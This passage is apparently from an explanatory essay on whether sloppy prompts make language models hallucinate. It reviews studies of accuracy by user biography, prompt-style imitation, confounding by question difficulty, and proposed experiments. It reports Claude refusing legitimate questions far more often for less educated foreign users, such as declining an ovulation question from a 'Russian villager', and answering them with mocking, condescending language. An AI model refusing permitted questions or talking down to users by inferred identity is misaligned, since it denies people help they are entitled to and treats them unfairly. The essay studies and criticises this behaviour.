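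Claude also refused to choose an answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Neither trait alone had this effect, since Claude refused 3.0% of the time for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. In one case, Claude declined to tell a Russian villager when ovulation occurs because the question was unrelated to fishing, cars or folk music. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of the responses they checked for less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones.

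This design keeps the question identical and changes only the added text about the writer, so any difference must come from that text and not from misspelt, vague or harder wording. But the added text could matter for reasons other than the user's education. To check this, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, changing only the education and the country. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

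| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's score fell 26 points for the less educated Iranian, which fits the explanation well. GPT-4's score barely changed. Llama's score was almost as low for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the presence of a biography, rather than its content, may have lowered it.

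Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so refusals lower it too. Part of Claude's drop in accuracy comes from refusals, which are unfair to the user but aren't hallucinations.

The biographies are also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and this may exaggerate the results. Some of Claude's replies suggest that it was playing the character. One began with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English" and then described what people worry about "in my village". A model playing Alexei may give the answer it expects from him, rather than judging that he deserves a worse one. Biographies based on real PhD students' web pages produced much smaller differences. GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between countries. Claude did worse for Iranian students than with no biography, but better for Chinese students on the questions about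 misconceptions.

The test also can't isolate the effect of dialect, because Jimmy's biography combines a caricature of Southern speech with a statement that he had little schooling, and either could have affected the answers. Separating the two would require giving the model the same life story in standard English and in an authentic dialect, followed by the same question.

In 2026, Sadi and colleagues measured how often five newer models included a safety warning in their answers. The models did so in 94.4% of answers to physicians and 89.6% of answers to researchers, close to the 90.8% for anonymous users. The rate for patients was 99.2%, perhaps because their opening line mentioned a new prescription. The experiment didn't vary the user's education or English proficiency, or score accuracy by identity, so it can't confirm or refute the earlier result.

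A few typos, however, reveal much less about a writer than a paragraph about village life, and highly educated people make typos too, especially on phones. The MIT study of patients' messages found that style alone can affect a model, but typos had little effect on how often models recommended home care. Some chat apps store details about users and add them to later conversations, which makes an ordinary chat more like the biography experiment. But those details would affect carefully written questions as much as careless ones.

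A better test of the link with bad writing would put the mistakes in an irrelevant opening sentence and leave the question free of errors. Accuracy should then fall if models infer something about the writer and answer accordingly, but not if typos do harm only by damaging the words in the question.

### Matching the quality of the prompt

A model might also imitate a prompt's quality without inferring anything about the writer. Pretraining teaches it to continue text in a way that fits what came before, and badly written text is often followed by more bad writing. If badly written pages also contain more false statements, a badly written prompt could make the model more likely to produce them.

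Zhou and colleagues provide evidence for part of this account. They had a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at set levels of skill, from 1 to 4, in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The models they tested mirrored a prompt's organization and vocabulary but not its misspellings.

The effect on overall quality was modest. A one-point improvement in one of these skills went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 for a model with ten times as many parameters. Content and mechanics mattered most, so spelling and punctuation may affect reply quality even though models don't copy the mistakes. Grammar mattered less, and in pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies.

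Some of the loss probably comes from missing information. The instructions for the lowest level of content called for ideas that were vague, off-topic or insufficient, which describes an underspecified prompt more than clumsy English. The judge model was given a good translation of the original request, so it could mark down a reply for missing something that the weak version had left out. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some of the meaning may have been lost.

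Imitation also doesn't easily explain hallucination because the models didn't copy the most visible faults. Further training has evidently taught them to write correctly whatever the user writes, and it may also have kept the prompt's style from affecting whether their replies are true. Organization and vocabulary did carry over, so a defender of the imitation explanation can argue that training only partly removed the prompt's influence. But these were writing tasks scored for quality, and a dull, poorly organized email can be entirely true. To test whether a prompt's style also affects accuracy, researchers would have to ask factual questions at several levels of fluency, keep all the necessary information in each version, and check the claims in the replies.

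### Hard questions and selective memory

People could get the impression that careless prompts cause hallucinations even if spelling and grammar had no effect. They may write carelessly when they are unsure what they want to know or don't know the right terms, and a model is also more likely to fail in these situations, which would make the difficulty of the question a confounder.

Suppose a model gets 5% of easy questions wrong and 40% of hard ones, however they are written. Users send it 500 careful and 500 careless messages, and more of the careless ones are hard.

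| | Careful messages | Careless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 400 | 200 |
| Hard questions | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 130 |
| Share wrong | 12% | 26% |

Careless messages get more than twice as many wrong answers, although rewriting them neatly would change nothing.

Memory could widen the gap. Users can blame a wrong answer on the messy prompt that preceded it, which may make the error easier to remember, but they have no reason to remember a messy prompt that worked. If these users remember 60% of the errors that followed careless messages and 30% of the other errors, they will recall 78 of the first kind and 18 of the second. About four in five of the errors they remember will have followed careless messages, and they will have forgotten most of the 370 careless messages that got correct answers.

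Retrying can also mislead users. Someone who gets a wrong answer often rewrites the question more neatly and sends it again. If the model answers that question correctly half the time, however it is worded, half of these second attempts will succeed, and the user will naturally credit the neater wording.

Users are also unlikely to be able to notice the true effect of typos in ordinary use. If typos raised the error rate from 20% to 22%, a comparison of separate messages would need about 6,500 with typos and 6,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If a user sees a clear pattern after a few dozen chats, it probably has another cause.

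This explanation assumes that careless messages contain harder questions, which may not be true. People might take more care over hard questions because those questions matter more to them, or because they expect the model to struggle. Experts may also ask harder questions in more polished prose. Confounding would then hide some of the harm from bad writing. The numbers above show that the impression could arise without any effect of grammar, but not that it did.

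Researchers can avoid guessing the direction by starting with messages that people actually sent. They would correct only the spelling and grammar of the careless ones, without adding information, and send both versions several times in new chats. People who couldn't see the prompts would then check every reply for false claims. If difficulty causes the extra false claims, the corrected messages should produce as many as the originals, and both should produce more than messages that were careful from the start. If grammar causes them, the corrected messages should produce fewer than the originals.

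In another version of the experiment, the researchers would ask the senders what they had left out and add it to the messages. If that prevented more falsehoods than correcting the spelling did, hurried messages would cause errors mainly because they leave out information, rather than because of the typos that users blame.
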